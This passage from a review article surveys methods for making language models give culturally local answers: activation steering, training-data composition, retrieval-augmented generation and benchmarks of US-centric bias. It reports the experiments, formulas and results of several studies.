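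Putting a single local word in front of the question sharply reduced the gap for every model and language. For Turkey, the word was "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" or "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye), and the other countries had their own words. "Istanbul" is a strong hint when the question is about cities, but "baklava" is not a direct clue to Turkish first names. A model that picks the right name after reading "baklava" must already have associated the word with Turkish names.

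Naming the country in the prompt made the models' open-ended writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, collected 30 answers to each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, acting as judge, also rated the answers as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country.

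### Finding the layers and building the vector

To find out where a cultural cue takes effect inside Gemma 2 9B, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. The model reads a question in English: is a common name here (1) George or (2) Sergey? Normally it picks George.
2. The model reads the same question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B.
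3. The researchers copy the last token's activations at one layer from the Russian run into the English run.
4. They record the new answer to the English question and repeat the process at other layers.

The labels show what the copy carried over. If the model still answers "1", the copy had no effect. If it answers "A" or "B", the copy carried over a finished answer from the Russian run. If it answers "2", the copy carried over only the Russian context, which the model then applied to the English question.

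The probability of "2" rose at around layer 23 and dropped at around layer 30. Copying activations from a prompt that named the country produced a stronger effect at the same layers. Language and an explicit mention of the country therefore seem to work through the same part of the model, with language as the weaker cue.

The next step was to produce this effect without a second prompt. Let *D*⁺ be a set of questions that begin with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and let *D*⁻ be the same questions without it. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations at a chosen layer:

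$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for the last token of prompt *x*. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, and leaves mainly the effect of mentioning Turkey. While the model writes its answer, the software adds the vector to the activations, multiplied by a strength α:

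$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + \alpha v$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average activations are (3, 1) with Turkey and (1, 2) without it, the vector is the difference, (2, −1). With α at 2, adding twice this vector changes activations of (0, 4) to (4, 2). A negative α subtracts the vector instead, which made answers more American in the experiment.

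### How much a single vector recovers

The table gives the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that fitted the culture, at the best layer and strength for each vector. The "universal" vector for each culture is the average of the other cultures' vectors, so Turkey's is made without the Turkish prompts.

| Culture | No country named | Universal vector | Culture's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
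| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

On average, a culture's own vector produced a little under half as much improvement as naming the country. The proportion was about a quarter for France and over 60% for Russia.

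The vectors also worked outside the task and language they came from. A vector computed only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers from 42.6% to 66.7% on questions about cities. On questions about food, traditions and laws, it raised the share from 55.7% to 63.5%, slightly more than the vectors computed from all the tasks did. Vectors computed from English prompts made answers in the other languages more local. This is good evidence that the model has some general representation of a culture, since a list of Turkish names would not help with a question about drinks.

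The universal vector matters most for the claim that users need not name a culture, because every other vector requires somebody to choose a country first. It is meant to make the model follow the language of the question. It produced just over a quarter of the improvement that came from naming the country.

The universal vector may do even less than that. In most of the questions the wrong answer was American, so a vector that only steered the model away from American answers would also have scored well. For the United States, the universal vector worked best when the researchers subtracted it, which fits this explanation.

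Veselovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each culture. The universal vector raised the share of local answers from 28.6% to 56.5% for Russia and from 28.5% to 44.1% for Turkey, but only from 23.3% to 29.2% for France. A model that ruled out the American option and guessed among the rest would choose the local answer 25% of the time, so for Russia and Turkey the vector probably does more than rule out the American option. This evidence isn't conclusive, because ruling out the American option would also raise the share of local answers if the model already ranked them second.

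In open-ended writing, steering did better than naming the country on some measures. Gemma's steered answers were more varied in all five languages. GPT-4o judged them less stereotyped in every language except French and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. However, no one from these cultures rated the texts, and some of the published samples describe traditions from roughly the right part of the world but the wrong country. Asked for a traditional dance, the model with the Turkish vector described the dabke, which it correctly said comes from the Levant. With the Bangladeshi vector, it described Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India.

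### Local answers and shared facts

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, studied the effects of training a model to share knowledge between languages. Such training helps with questions that should get the same answer in every language, such as how much of the human body is water. But it could also lead a model to give 911 as the emergency number everywhere.

One study tested Gemma 3 12B in six languages on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Global MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, where the answer should not depend on the language. BLEnD covers everyday life in particular countries, and the researchers removed the country names so that the model had to infer the country from the language. All four methods of sharing knowledge across languages raised the average score on Global MMLU and lowered it on BLEnD. Cross-lingual optimisation,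 for example, gained 1.9 points on Global MMLU and lost 3.4 on BLEnD.

Han and colleagues then added a local steering vector to a model they had trained on translated instructions. They built the vector in the same way as Veselovsky and colleagues. For comparison, they also tried a vector that pushes activations towards English.

| Steering at a middle layer | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.74% | 46.90% |
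| Towards English | 59.90% (+0.16) | 46.45% (−0.45) |
| Towards the local culture | 59.60% (−0.14) | 48.12% (+1.22) |

The local vector recovered some of the lost performance while barely lowering the score on shared facts, but its 1.22-point gain is much smaller than the gains in the earlier experiment. Of the model's 48 layers, the English vector worked best at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28, where it no longer lowered the score on shared facts. Adding each vector at its best layer, which Han and colleagues call surgical steering, improved both scores.

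Steering did not remove the preference for English-speaking countries. When a non-English question offered an answer associated with the United States or Britain, even the steered version of the original model chose it 30.2% of the time. Steering also helped least in the models with the strongest cross-lingual training. Han and colleagues conclude that this training permanently erases some cultural detail. They may be right, but the detail could also remain in a form that adding a single vector cannot recover.

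### Better vectors from sparse features

Averaging activations is a crude way to find a direction, because each number in a model's activations helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, of which only a few are nonzero at once. The entries in this list, called features, often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as olive oil or East Asian place names.

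*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) learns a steering vector in this longer list. Like DPO, it uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it trains only the vector, not the model's weights. Adding the vector should make the preferred answer more likely, and subtracting it should make that answer less likely. Training the vector for Gemma 2 2B took ten minutes on eight graphics processors.

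Their questions cover 15 cultural settings in five languages, including countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco. The table shows results for some of these settings on multiple-choice questions that did not name the country. The averaged vector is the simpler kind described above.

| Setting | No steering | Averaged vector | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 37.0% | 58.4% | 68.2% |
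| Portugal | 28.7% | 39.8% | 52.3% |
| Egypt | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| Levant | 10.3% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Morocco | 12.6% | 10.4% | 14.0% |

YaPO's gains were large for Nepal and Portugal and tiny for Morocco and the Levant. For Nepal, steering without naming the country scored higher than naming it without steering (43.7%), the reverse of what Veselovsky and colleagues found. This is likely because YaPO trains on answers to similar questions, all of them written by Google's Gemini. The vector may therefore reflect what correct answers in this dataset tend to look like, as well as drawing out the model's knowledge of Nepal.

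The averaged vectors made longer answers much worse. In Portuguese, the judge's average score for open-ended answers fell from 5.22 to 2.51 out of 10, while with YaPO it was 5.23. YaPO raised the average for India and Nepal from 3.95 to 4.82 but lowered the average in English from 6.27 to 6.00. Bounhar and colleagues found that a model's accuracy often collapsed when the strength of the averaged vectors passed a narrow range, whereas YaPO's vectors could be used at much higher strengths.

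The advantage nearly disappeared with the larger Gemma 2 9B, which they tested only in Arabic. When the questions didn't name a country, the model scored 21.8% unsteered, 21.9% with averaged vectors and 22.6% with YaPO. They had not tuned YaPO's strength for this model, so it might do somewhat better with tuning. Steering had little effect on the smaller model's general knowledge. Every method stayed within about one point of its unsteered score of 57.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

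Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built steering vectors from selected features instead of training them. They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through three models, kept the features that best indicated which country a statement was about, and built each country's vector from the features that set it apart. They then compared steering with the prompt "I am from…" on creative writing tasks. With Gemma 2 9B, two judge models rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%. They also rated the steered text better at mentioning less common aspects of the culture, by 53% to 17%.

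This supports the idea that models know more about a culture than an ordinary prompt brings out. Steering also improved answers to prompts that already named the country, so a developer could combine steering with such prompts. But "I am from…" was the weakest of the three country prompts in the July 2026 survey test, so a better prompt might have narrowed steering's lead.

### Vectors built from language alone

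If language and culture share the same part of the model, a vector for the Korean language might bring out knowledge about Korea. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, tried this in a competition on everyday cultural knowledge. They built each language's vector without cultural data, by averaging the model's activations on 1,000 ordinary sentences from a translation dataset and subtracting the average for all the other languages.

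Their system, based on Qwen2.5 72B, answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and came seventh of 17 teams. The winner scored 96.78%. Steering contributed little to the system's score, because the prompt already named the region and the model was already strong. In later tests, the steering vectors added at most 1.5 points in any one locale and lowered scores in others. The average change across locales was under half a point.

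Al Ghussin and colleagues also tried random vectors of the same length, which had almost no effect. The language vectors had larger effects, so they carried some relevant information, but they helped only about half the time. One problem is that Spain, Mexico and Ecuador all got the same Spanish vector. The match was even looser where the dataset lacked a suitable language variety. For example, Chinese-language questions about Singapore got the Malay vector.

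Veselovsky and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. Vectors built by subtracting English questions from their translations produced an average gain of about 7 points, well below the gain from prompts that named the country. For Russia, the translation vector raised the share of local answers from 53.2% to 61.4%, while the country vector raised it to 79.3%. A translation vector probably contains a lot of information about grammar and script, and only a little about where the speaker lives.

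### Steering values

Values raise a different problem, because a developer may want to change one without changing another. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three small models along each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map separately. They turned the ten survey questions behind the map into 600 dilemmas with two options. In one, the choice is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They compared the probabilities of the two options instead of asking for an opinion, because models often refuse direct questions about values or give a neutral score.

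Each vector came from the difference between the activations for the two options, such as the secular and the traditional one. It therefore represents a value and not a country, and the developer sets the strength to suit Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. The researchers measured side effects with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\text{movement along the other axis}|}{|\text{movement along the intended axis}|}$$

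A ratio of 0 means only the intended value changed. The three models averaged between 0.72 and 0.81, so steering a model one unit towards secular values also moved it about three quarters of a unit along the axis between survival and self-expression. This makes it hard to represent countries that are secular but put security first, such as several in Eastern Europe.

Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a genuine pattern. But with a correlation of that size, many countries do not fit the pattern, and if countries' scores are equally spread out on both axes, it implies a smaller side effect than the one in the models. The ratio also counts movement in either direction, so random shifts make it larger.

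Combining a vector with a detailed description of the country's values brought the models closer to the survey results, on average, than either did alone. It also reduced Llama's ratio from 0.72 to 0.53. But the models lost some general ability. In the worst case, Gemma's score on Global MMLU fell from 60.8% to 53.0%, while Qwen lost 3 points and Llama about 2. These losses are much larger than those in the tests of cultural facts, perhaps because these models are small and received both a long prompt and changes at four layers.

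### Why the gains vary

Much of the variation in steering results comes from the text used to build the vector. Prompts that differ only in whether they name a country give a cleaner direction than sentences in different languages. The layer and strength matter nearly as much, and settings that work in one case don't carry over to others. For Qwen2.5 72B, Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the best layer was 2 for multiple-choice questions and 8 for short answers, although they had used layer 26 in the competition. Developers would need test questions for each culture to find good settings, and low-resource cultures have the fewest such questions.

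A fixed vector also pushes the answer to every question in the same direction. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) suggests this is one reason that using one vector per country did poorly in its comparison, where the target had six separate attributes. It may also explain the dabke, because a vector strong enough to move answers away from America can be too imprecise to distinguish Turkey from Syria.

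Some reported gains may come from steering the model towards an answer letter rather than a cultural meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, then changed which letter stood for which answer. The vectors mostly kept pushing towards the old letter instead of the intended meaning, though on another dataset of social judgments they followed the meaning. Veselovsky and colleagues removed the option numbers before computing their vectors, which makes this error less likely in their results.

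Features with a clear meaning are not necessarily useful for steering a model either. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models norms that contradicted a country's actual norms and looked for features that were active when a model resisted them. These features were far more useful for predicting the model's response than for changing it.

In the most direct comparison, naming the country in the prompt is more accurate than steering for cultural facts, and unlike steering, it works on closed models. The case for steering is stronger in open-ended writing, where it kept more of the variety that a country prompt removes.

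## The case for changing the data a model learns from or looks up

Cultural prompts, preference tuning and steering all work with what a model has already learned. Supporters of changing the data think this limits all three, because a model cannot prefer a dish or a custom that it has barely seen. A developer can instead add local text to the training data, or let the model look facts up as it answers. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) gives Latin America as a case where looking facts up makes sense, because many facts about the region are too rare in training text for models to memorise reliably.

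### An early comparison with prompting

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, tried both more diverse training data and prompting. They asked models in English and other languages for lists of ten items, such as public holidays, songs, books or mountains, and used Wikipedia to count how many of the ten belonged to a culture of that language. New Year's Day counted for every language, but Thanksgiving only for English. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. When asked in Chinese for public holidays, it included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day.

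To test the effect of data, researchers in one study compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu whose training data contained a much larger share of Chinese text. To test prompting, they added "In the culture of" and the name of the language to the questions they asked ChatGPT. They also gave the models the World Values Survey's questions and a political quiz, and measured how far the models' answers were from local people's.

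| Model | Local items out of 10 | Distance on values | Distance on politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in Chinese | 1.8 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| ERNIE Bot, in Chinese | 7.6 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT, non-English average | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT, non-English average, culture named | 9.9 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

A vaguer prompt, which told ChatGPT to consider the culture associated with the question's language, scored only 1.1. ChatGPT tended to reply that it had no culture.

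Wang and colleagues call more diverse training data the fundamental solution and prompting the cheaper one. They argue that prompting is enough for holidays and songs, which ChatGPT already knew, but that values require knowledge found mainly in local text. Their results only weakly support the claim about values, because ERNIE Bot and the prompted ChatGPT were equally far from local values, and ERNIE Bot's figure is for Chinese while ChatGPT's is an average over several languages. ChatGPT's score of 9.9 for listing local items weakens the case for changing the data, because the model must already have learned those items. But they were famous items from cultures with widely spoken languages, so the score is little evidence of what ChatGPT knows about Assam or Northern Nigeria.

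The comparison between ERNIE Bot and GPT-4 cannot isolate the effect of data, because the two models come from different companies and also differ in size, design, later training and perhaps hidden instructions. Any of these differences could explain why one lists Chinese songs and the other American ones. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 7.0 in Chinese, nearly as high as ERNIE Bot. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's later safety training, mostly in English, shifted its newer models toward English-speaking culture. If so, GPT-4's low score may have had little to do with how much Chinese text was in its pretraining data.

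A controlled test would train the same model twice and change only the data. The Swallow models come closer to this, but they received Japanese instruction tuning as well as extra Japanese pretraining text, so the text alone may not explain their higher scores on Japanese questions.

### What the training text contains

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tagged 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets and released them as CultureMarkers. They used a language model, Command A, to label each sample's subject, its task, the place it concerned and the kind of culture involved, if any. A separate program identified the language. The kinds of culture were knowledge (such as facts about festivals), preferences (such as moral views), dynamics (how people behave in a situation) and bias, with a general category for everything else. For example, a request for a formal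 email to a boss in Korea counts as dynamics, while "Talk in Korean" counts as no culture.

| Dataset | Purpose | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, with examples from a multilingual community | 68.0% |
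| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI systems | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a funnel in which cultural content shrinks at each stage of training, but in their figures the preference data has a larger cultural share than the instruction data. Part of the drop after pretraining also comes from their method, which tagged whole documents from CulturaX but only the prompts from the later datasets. A long web page is more likely to contain a cultural reference than a short question.

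The change in subject matter explains much of the rest. Mathematics, which rarely has cultural content, makes up about 42% of the Dolci sample and 89% of the OpenThoughts sample. But the cultural share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it was 88% in CulturaX, 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback. Dolci also has only half the cultural share of the real conversations in ShareLM, so it gives models less training on cultural requests than their users might want.

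The exact percentages are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as cultural. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among three native speakers on the culture label ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean across seven language settings. The tagger's agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Agreement about places was much higher in most languages.

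The place tags were strongly imbalanced, with India first in both CulturaX and Dolci. The 50 most common places in CulturaX included only one in Africa, one in South America and one in North America. This ranking doesn't show how often each place appears in the full corpus, because Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents in English and up to 10,000 in each other language. Equal samples favour countries with many written languages, which probably raised India's rank.

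The tags also show why text in a language may not help everyone who speaks it. Among the cultural samples in Portuguese that concerned a particular place, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. In Spanish, 32% were about Spain and 4% about Chile. Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but the share of cultural content soon stopped rising. Translation adds even less, because a maths problem about dollars still uses dollars after it is translated into Amharic.

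To test whether the tags could improve a model, Sahu and colleagues ran two experiments with Tiny Aya, which has 3.35 billion parameters. In the first, they gave the finished model extra training on only the cultural examples from a multilingual version of Dolci. In the second, they trained the base model on all the examples, with or without tags. They placed the tags between the prompt and the answer, and removed many of them at random so that the model would learn to supply them itself. A model trained this way can note that a question is about Korean manners, for example, before answering it.

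| Test | Finished model, before → after cultural examples | Base model, trained without → with tags |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 32.8 → 32.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 67.0 → 67.0 | 41.3 → 47.3 |
| Global MMLU (academic subjects) | 53.5 → 51.9 | 44.9 → 47.2 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 60.1 → 55.1 | 55.1 → 55.1 |

Sahu and colleagues found that adding extra cultural examples barely improved the model's cultural scores and made it worse at maths. They note that other researchers have had more success with data written specifically about cultures. Their own examples came from a general dataset, and most were translated from English.

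The tags raised the etiquette score by 8 points, but this doesn't support the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*. Both versions of the model learned from the same examples, so the tags must have helped the model use what those examples contained. The tags added no facts about daily life, and the score on everyday facts fell slightly. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the tagged model scored lower on etiquette than the untagged one, at 64.7% compared with 68.6%. Each figure comes from a single run.

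### Looking facts up

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model new text without retraining it. A typical system works like this:

1. An embedding model turns every document in a collection into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. It does the same with the user's question.
3. The system finds the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. Some systems then use a second model, a reranker, to put the candidates in a better order.
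4. The system adds the top few documents to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the document's vector *d*:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, compared two ways for a model to look up cultural information, a purpose-built collection and a web search. The collection had about 468,000 entries, mostly summaries of Wikipedia articles and the names of dishes, artworks and landmarks. It also included customs taken from TikTok and Reddit, and a list of known stereotypes. They tested the collection with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B by inserting at most five entries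 into each prompt. In some versions, the model first discarded entries that it judged irrelevant. Web search was available only for Gemini.

Search improved Gemini's accuracy on BLEnD's questions about daily life in ten countries and NormAd's stories about etiquette. On a multiple-choice question about the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini chose Real Madrid without search but correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club, when it could search. On all the questions about Ethiopia, it scored 60.3% with no retrieval, 62.9% with the best version of the collection and 74.2% with search.

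The collection helped GPT-4o mini on BLEnD, but across the three models its best version was not significantly better than no retrieval. Many facts were missing, and for NormAd the system often found an entry about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. The collection also leaned toward the United States, which was the subject of about 19% of the Wikipedia entries and 25% of the entries from social media.

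Search made stereotyping worse in another test, in which the models read a sentence such as "I know a person who is a fighter" and either chose the person's nationality from four options or said they were unsure. Being unsure was the only correct answer. Gemini did best without retrieval and chose the stereotyped nationality much more often with search. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues think that a model can treat a stereotype as fact when a web page repeats it. The purpose-built collection did not have this effect overall, even though it contained thousands of stereotypes. This may be because it labelled each one as a stereotype, which web pages rarely do.

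Finally, nine people from each of the ten countries rated how culturally informed Gemini's stories about their own country were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither form of retrieval made a significant difference to the ratings, and the results did not depend on the rater's country. With 90 raters giving 30 ratings each, the study was large enough to detect a fairly small effect.

Some of the stories with retrieval did contain more local detail, such as enchiladas verdes and pozole at a Mexican family meal. But with search, Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, and raters scored those answers low. A better prompt might fix that. Still, the result matches that of the interview scripts, where Wikipedia passages did not help GPT-4o either. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues distinguish between knowing facts about a culture and writing like somebody who has lived in it,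 and retrieval supplies only the facts. Even when a choice depends on facts, putting them in the prompt does not always change what a model chooses.

### Which documents reach the answer

Retrieval can also bring back the preference it was meant to correct. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, tested this with English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic versions of invented documents about a festival and a war, so that the models could not rely on memory. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, compared with about 20% if language made no difference.

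They then gave language models two documents in different languages that disagreed or contained different facts. When one was in the language of the question, the models based 42% of their answers on that document and about 30% on the other. Fewer than 9% of answers drew on both. A person asking in Hindi about a border dispute with China would therefore tend to get the account written in Hindi.

This can help a Japanese user with a question about Japan, but many people ask in languages with few documents. When neither document was in the language of the question, models preferred documents in high-resource languages, which have the most text. They used English documents 49% of the time, German 44%, Chinese 42%, Hindi 41% and Arabic 40%. The differences are modest, and machine translation may have made the Hindi and Arabic documents harder to use. Preferences were less consistent at the search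 stage, where Arabic was the second most preferred language for several embedding models.

Other studies also suggest that a local document can exist and still not affect the answer. *All Languages Matter* (2026) finds that rerankers favour documents in English and in the language of the question. Together, these made up around 60% of the candidate documents with one widely used reranker. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) measures how accurately models cite their sources and finds that the preference for some languages grows when the document to cite is in a lower-resource language, such as Bengali or Swahili.

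### Preference or missing documents?

Many systems translate a question into English before searching, and this often improves the answers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argue that the main reason is that the passages needed to answer test questions are mostly in English, rather than that models handle English better. In the benchmark they studied, English Wikipedia contained the right passage for 73% of queries, while the German, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Chinese editions each contained it for less than 1.5%. A system that searched for the right passage with no language preference would still return mostly English ones.

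To separate the two explanations, they start with a raw score *s*, which measures how strongly a search system favours documents in one language for questions in another. They then predict this score from a list of circumstances, φ. The list includes how often each language appears among the candidates, the size of its document collection, the length of its passages, how often it contains the right answer, and how many questions concern its region. The prediction uses ridge regression, which finds weights β that fit the scores while a penalty λ keeps them small:

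$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum \left(s - \phi^\top \beta\right)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

The adjusted score, called DeLP, is the part that the circumstances don't explain, plus the average raw score μ to keep it on a familiar scale:

$$\text{DeLP} = s - \phi^\top \hat{\beta} + \mu$$

For questions in Chinese, the raw scores were almost equal, at 45.8 for Chinese documents and 45.4 for English ones. After the adjustment, they were 50.6 and 38.7. Park and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference for English comes mostly from where the evidence is located, and that search systems prefer documents in the language of the question.

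The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. English documents still had the highest adjusted scores for questions in French, Italian and Spanish. The list φ also includes an indicator for whether the question and document are in the same language. Without the penalty, the regression would attribute any average advantage of matching languages to this indicator and remove it from the adjusted scores. How much of that advantage remains in the scores therefore depends on the choice of λ.

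The proposed remedy, DELTA, rewrites the question before the search. For a question in Korean, a language model translates it into English, finds the names of the main people or things in both languages, adds alternative names and a hint about the region, and estimates how likely the question is to concern a particular culture. DELTA then combines these into one long query. If the question seems clearly cultural, DELTA includes the Korean wording up to three times to give it more weight in the search. Otherwise, it includes the English wording twice.

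The table shows averages over seven languages other than English. The score is the share of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Model | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 58.0 |

DELTA beat plain translation with all three models and needed no changes to the documents or the search system. It made answers to English questions worse, by 6 points with Qwen, because the query for those questions mostly repeats itself.

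Most of the improvement over the original question seems to come from the English wording. When Park and colleagues kept the retrieved documents fixed and changed only the question, adding the English translation raised the average score from 63.1 to 71.6, and adding the names and hints as well raised it to 72.9. They explain that the local names help the system find the right English pages. This is useful for a Korean speaker, but the system still relies on what English Wikipedia says about Korea.

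The benchmark can't show how well DELTA finds local knowledge, because few of its questions require such knowledge. Even for questions about a particular region, the local Wikipedia had the right page in only 7% (Chinese) to 25% (Russian) of cases across eight languages. A fairer test would use questions that only local pages answer, though for a low-resource culture someone might first have to write those pages.

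## Do models lack local knowledge or fail to use it?

The right remedy depends on why a model gets a local answer wrong. Prompts and steering can bring out a fact that the model has learned but doesn't use, while a missing fact has to come from training data or retrieval.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall when asked. A model can also fail a cultural question when it can recall the fact but answers as if the question didn't call for it. GPT-4o's orange pumpkin was an example, since naming Japan was enough to correct it.

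### Questions that never name a place

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google Research, tested what models assume when only the language hints at a country. Their benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the national emergency phone number or the start of the fiscal year. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for 49 locales. A locale is a language paired with a country where at least a million people speak it natively, so Spanish has 20 and Japanese has one.

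The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge model recorded which countries' answers each response gave as correct. Some American answers are also right elsewhere, so the measure of US bias subtracts these coincidences. For a language *L* with locales *C*_L, it is

$$B_{US} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathbb{1}\left[a_{US}(q) \in M(q,L)\right] - \frac{1}{|Q|\,|C_L|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c \in C_L}\mathbb{1}\left[a_{US}(q) = a_c(q)\right]$$

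Here *Q* is the set of questions, *M*(*q*, *L*) is the set of answers in the model's response, and *a*_c(*q*) is the correct answer for locale *c*. The first term is the share of responses that include the American answer. The second is the share of questions for which the American answer is also correct locally. If a model gives the American answer to five of ten questions in Japanese, and the American answer is correct for Japan on two of the ten, the bias is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

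Across the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in an average of 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%. The average bias was therefore 0.24, ranging from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The bias was strongest on questions about the state and its infrastructure (0.30) and weakest on questions about law (0.05).

| Type of response | What the model does | Example | Share of responses |
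|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gives the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Selection | Picks the option that matches the American answer when countries sharing a language differ | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it says 911, which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain | 8.7% |
| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to the correct local one | Asked in Korean for the phone code, it lists South Korea, the United States and Japan | 17.5% |
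| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it compares Spanish with English | 1.4% |

The other responses that gave the American answer were also correct locally. In cases of intrusion, the model gives the local fact, so it clearly has it. In cases of erasure, the model may have the French date and not produce it, or may not have it. Intrusion was more than twice as common as erasure, so missing facts can't explain most of the bias.

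LocQA also measures which countries a model favours among those that share a language. A country's score is its share of the model's answers divided by its share of the answers in the dataset, so a score above 1 means the model favours that country. In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher on average, though the number of speakers explained only 41% of the variation.

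Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open-weight models before and after instruction tuning. In every model family, the tuned version leaned more towards the United States, and larger models leaned more than smaller ones. But tuning usually reduced favouritism among countries that share a language.

The researchers think the rise in US bias and the fall in regional favouritism have the same cause. A base model tends to give one answer, while a model tuned to be helpful lists several, usually adding the United States. The increase in the number of answers correlated with the increase in US bias (0.95), but its correlation with the fall in regional favouritism was only 0.47 and not statistically significant.

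The formula accounts for part of the 0.95. A model that correctly lists 911 for Mexico and 112 for Spain gets full credit for including the American answer, but the second term counts 911 only for the Spanish-speaking countries that use it. A complete and accurate list therefore raises the bias score. This can't happen in Hebrew, Hindi, Italian or Japanese, which have one locale each, so they would give a cleaner test of the explanation.

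Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the questions with the locale named, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their errors (a correlation of 0.64). They take this as evidence that missing local knowledge is not the only reason models default to American answers.

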